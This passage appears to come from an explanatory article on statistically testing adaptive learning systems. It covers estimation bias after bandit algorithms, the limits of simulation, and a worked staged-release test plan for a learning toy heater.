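$$-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\ln T}} \text{ standard errors}$$

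For UCB1, that is a modest 0.13 standard errors after a thousand choices, and it shrinks very slowly, to 0.095 after a million. By this approximation, a one-sided test designed to wrongly reject an option 5% of the time would do so about 6.5% of the time after a thousand choices. Two-sided intervals are much less affected because the main errors at the two ends cancel.

Researchers have proposed several corrections:

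- Hadad and colleagues give each weighted result a second weight, chosen to stop rare choices from dominating. Their method needs known, positive probabilities for every choice. It can't rescue an option that the learner abandons after a few tries, and Wang and colleagues point out that inverse-probability methods don't directly apply to deterministic learners such as UCB1.
- Analysts can use wider intervals that remain valid however the learner chose. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) reviews these and other remedies, warns that such bounds can be too wide to be useful, and finds no "silver bullet".
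- Developers can make the learner more stable. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) investigates this for a popular algorithm that chooses options at random according to how likely each is to be best. The result is a different learner, which needs its own tests.

Testers who have many independent runs can often avoid the problem. If they record one result for each run, such as its worst hour or whether it ended badly, the results are independent and ordinary statistics apply. This works only for measures of the run itself. Averaging the option's estimated payment rate over 300 runs of the small example would still give about 0.375.

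### What if the simulator leaves out the surroundings that matter?

Most of these runs will be simulated, and simulated runs cannot show the effect of something the simulator omits, however many are done. For example, no run on the designer's model would have included the unmodelled dynamics in the counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that some makers of learning electronic-warfare systems didn't trust existing test facilities to reproduce realistic signals. All three programmes it consulted had started flight tests or were moving towards them, although the Center considers flight tests less rigorous. It recommends research into how realistic a test needs to be, so for now testers have no agreed standard.

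We can at least separate the two sources of risk. Suppose a fraction $q$ of real surroundings falls outside the simulated range, and the learner might fail in all of them. If the simulator is accurate within its range, the failure rate in use is at most

$$(1-q)\,p + q$$

With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 5%, this is about 6%. More simulation can reduce $p$ but not $q$. Field surveys can reduce the uncertainty about $q$. If engineers inspect 300 randomly chosen homes and find all of them within the range, they can be 95% confident that $q$ is below 1%.

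But the engineers have to know what to measure. If nobody thinks of sensor delay, a survey won't reveal it, though testing a real heater in a real room might. A survey also can't cover a type of radiator that comes on sale next year. An adversary who deliberately chooses the surroundings is even harder to allow for. Tate and colleagues warn that an adversary could teach a system a bad habit when little is at stake and exploit it later. Random sampling can't put a bound on the harm this could do, so testers have to search for the most damaging histories. The system also needs protection that doesn't depend on what it has learned.

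Given this objection, simulation can't be the only evidence, but it is still useful. A learner that fails in known surroundings is unlikely to be safe in unknown ones, and finding such failures in a simulator takes little effort.

### One complete test plan

Suppose a company wants to sell the toy heater with its learning switched on. It claims that at most 1% of 90-day runs fail in homes within a stated range of room sizes, heat losses and sensor delays. A run fails if, after the first day, the room stays more than 2 degrees from the target for six hours in a row. The claim applies to a stated version of the update rule with the starting value $\theta = 1$. The numbers below are illustrative.

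1. Check the update rule. Engineers feed recorded readings to a fresh copy and compare its $\theta$ with a separate calculation. This catches programming mistakes before anyone pays for longer tests.

2. Simulate families of surroundings. The company uses five: ordinary rooms, rooms that change during the run, rooms with faulty sensors, rooms whose heaters affect each other through a wall, and rooms whose occupants keep overriding the heater. To have 95% confidence in all five bounds together, it allows a 1% chance of error in each, which requires 459 clean runs per family and 2,295 altogether. In the fourth family, each group of connected rooms counts as one run.

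3. Test saved copies. The engineers freeze copies from days 1, 30 and 90 and test each in the same set of rooms. This measures retention and shows whether the heater becomes less reliable with experience.

4. Try real rooms. With 14 varied rooms, the company has a 95% chance of seeing any problem that affects a fifth of such rooms. It also compares the measured temperatures with the simulator's predictions.

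5. Release in stages. The heater goes to 30 randomly chosen homes, then 300, then everyone. Each of the first two stages lasts 90 days. A runtime monitor cuts the power at a fixed temperature whatever the heater has learned, and each heater learns only from its own home, which avoids interference through shared data. Another randomly chosen group gets frozen heaters, so that engineers can separate the effects of learning from those of the weather.

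6. Monitor everyone. The company tracks the same failures as in the tests, along with values of $\theta$ outside the range seen in testing and how often the monitor intervenes.

For the second step, *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) describes a useful way to organise simulations, although it is an early design for drones and reports no results. Each scenario records its goal, its environment, anything else that moves and the stresses it applies. The software controls the random seeds and logs the surroundings and the system's behaviour. After a failure, a language model proposes variations for developers to review, such as a stronger gust or an earlier loss of signal. The heater's engineers could use such variations to understand a failure, but they should count only randomly drawn runs towards the 459.

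If any of those runs fails, the company has to change the heater or weaken its claim. If it changes the update rule, it starts again from the first step and runs the simulations with new seeds. Otherwise, the engineers might have fixed the heater only for the cases they had already examined.

The stages limit harm but can't prevent it. After 30 homes without a failure, a failure rate of 9.5% is still plausible. That would mean about 28 failures in the next 300 homes, so the power cut-off has to make each one tolerable. After general release, a true failure rate of 1% would produce about 30 failures in 3,000 new homes. At that rate, chance alone would produce 40 or more about 5% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to stop sales and investigate at 40 failures, or sooner if the frozen heaters are doing better.

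The company should also publish the conditions that would void the result.

| What would void the result | How the company could notice |
|---|---|
| A change to the update rule, starting state, sensor software or power cut-off | Version records |
| A home outside the stated range | Checks at installation, and unusual values of $\theta$ |
| A run longer than 90 days without new evidence | The date of installation |
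| Heaters that begin to share data or learned states | Review of every software update |
| Real rooms that differ from the simulator's predictions | Comparison at each stage |
| Failed runs that engineers dropped, or a pass mark they changed after seeing results | A test protocol filed in advance |

The 90-day limit is a problem because customers will keep their heaters for years. The company could reset $\theta$ every 90 days, which would make each period a new run but discard what the heater had learned. Or it could keep monitoring the 300 homes from the second stage and extend the claim as their heaters age. Those homes would always be 90 days ahead of the first customers in the general release, so a slow failure would probably appear there first.
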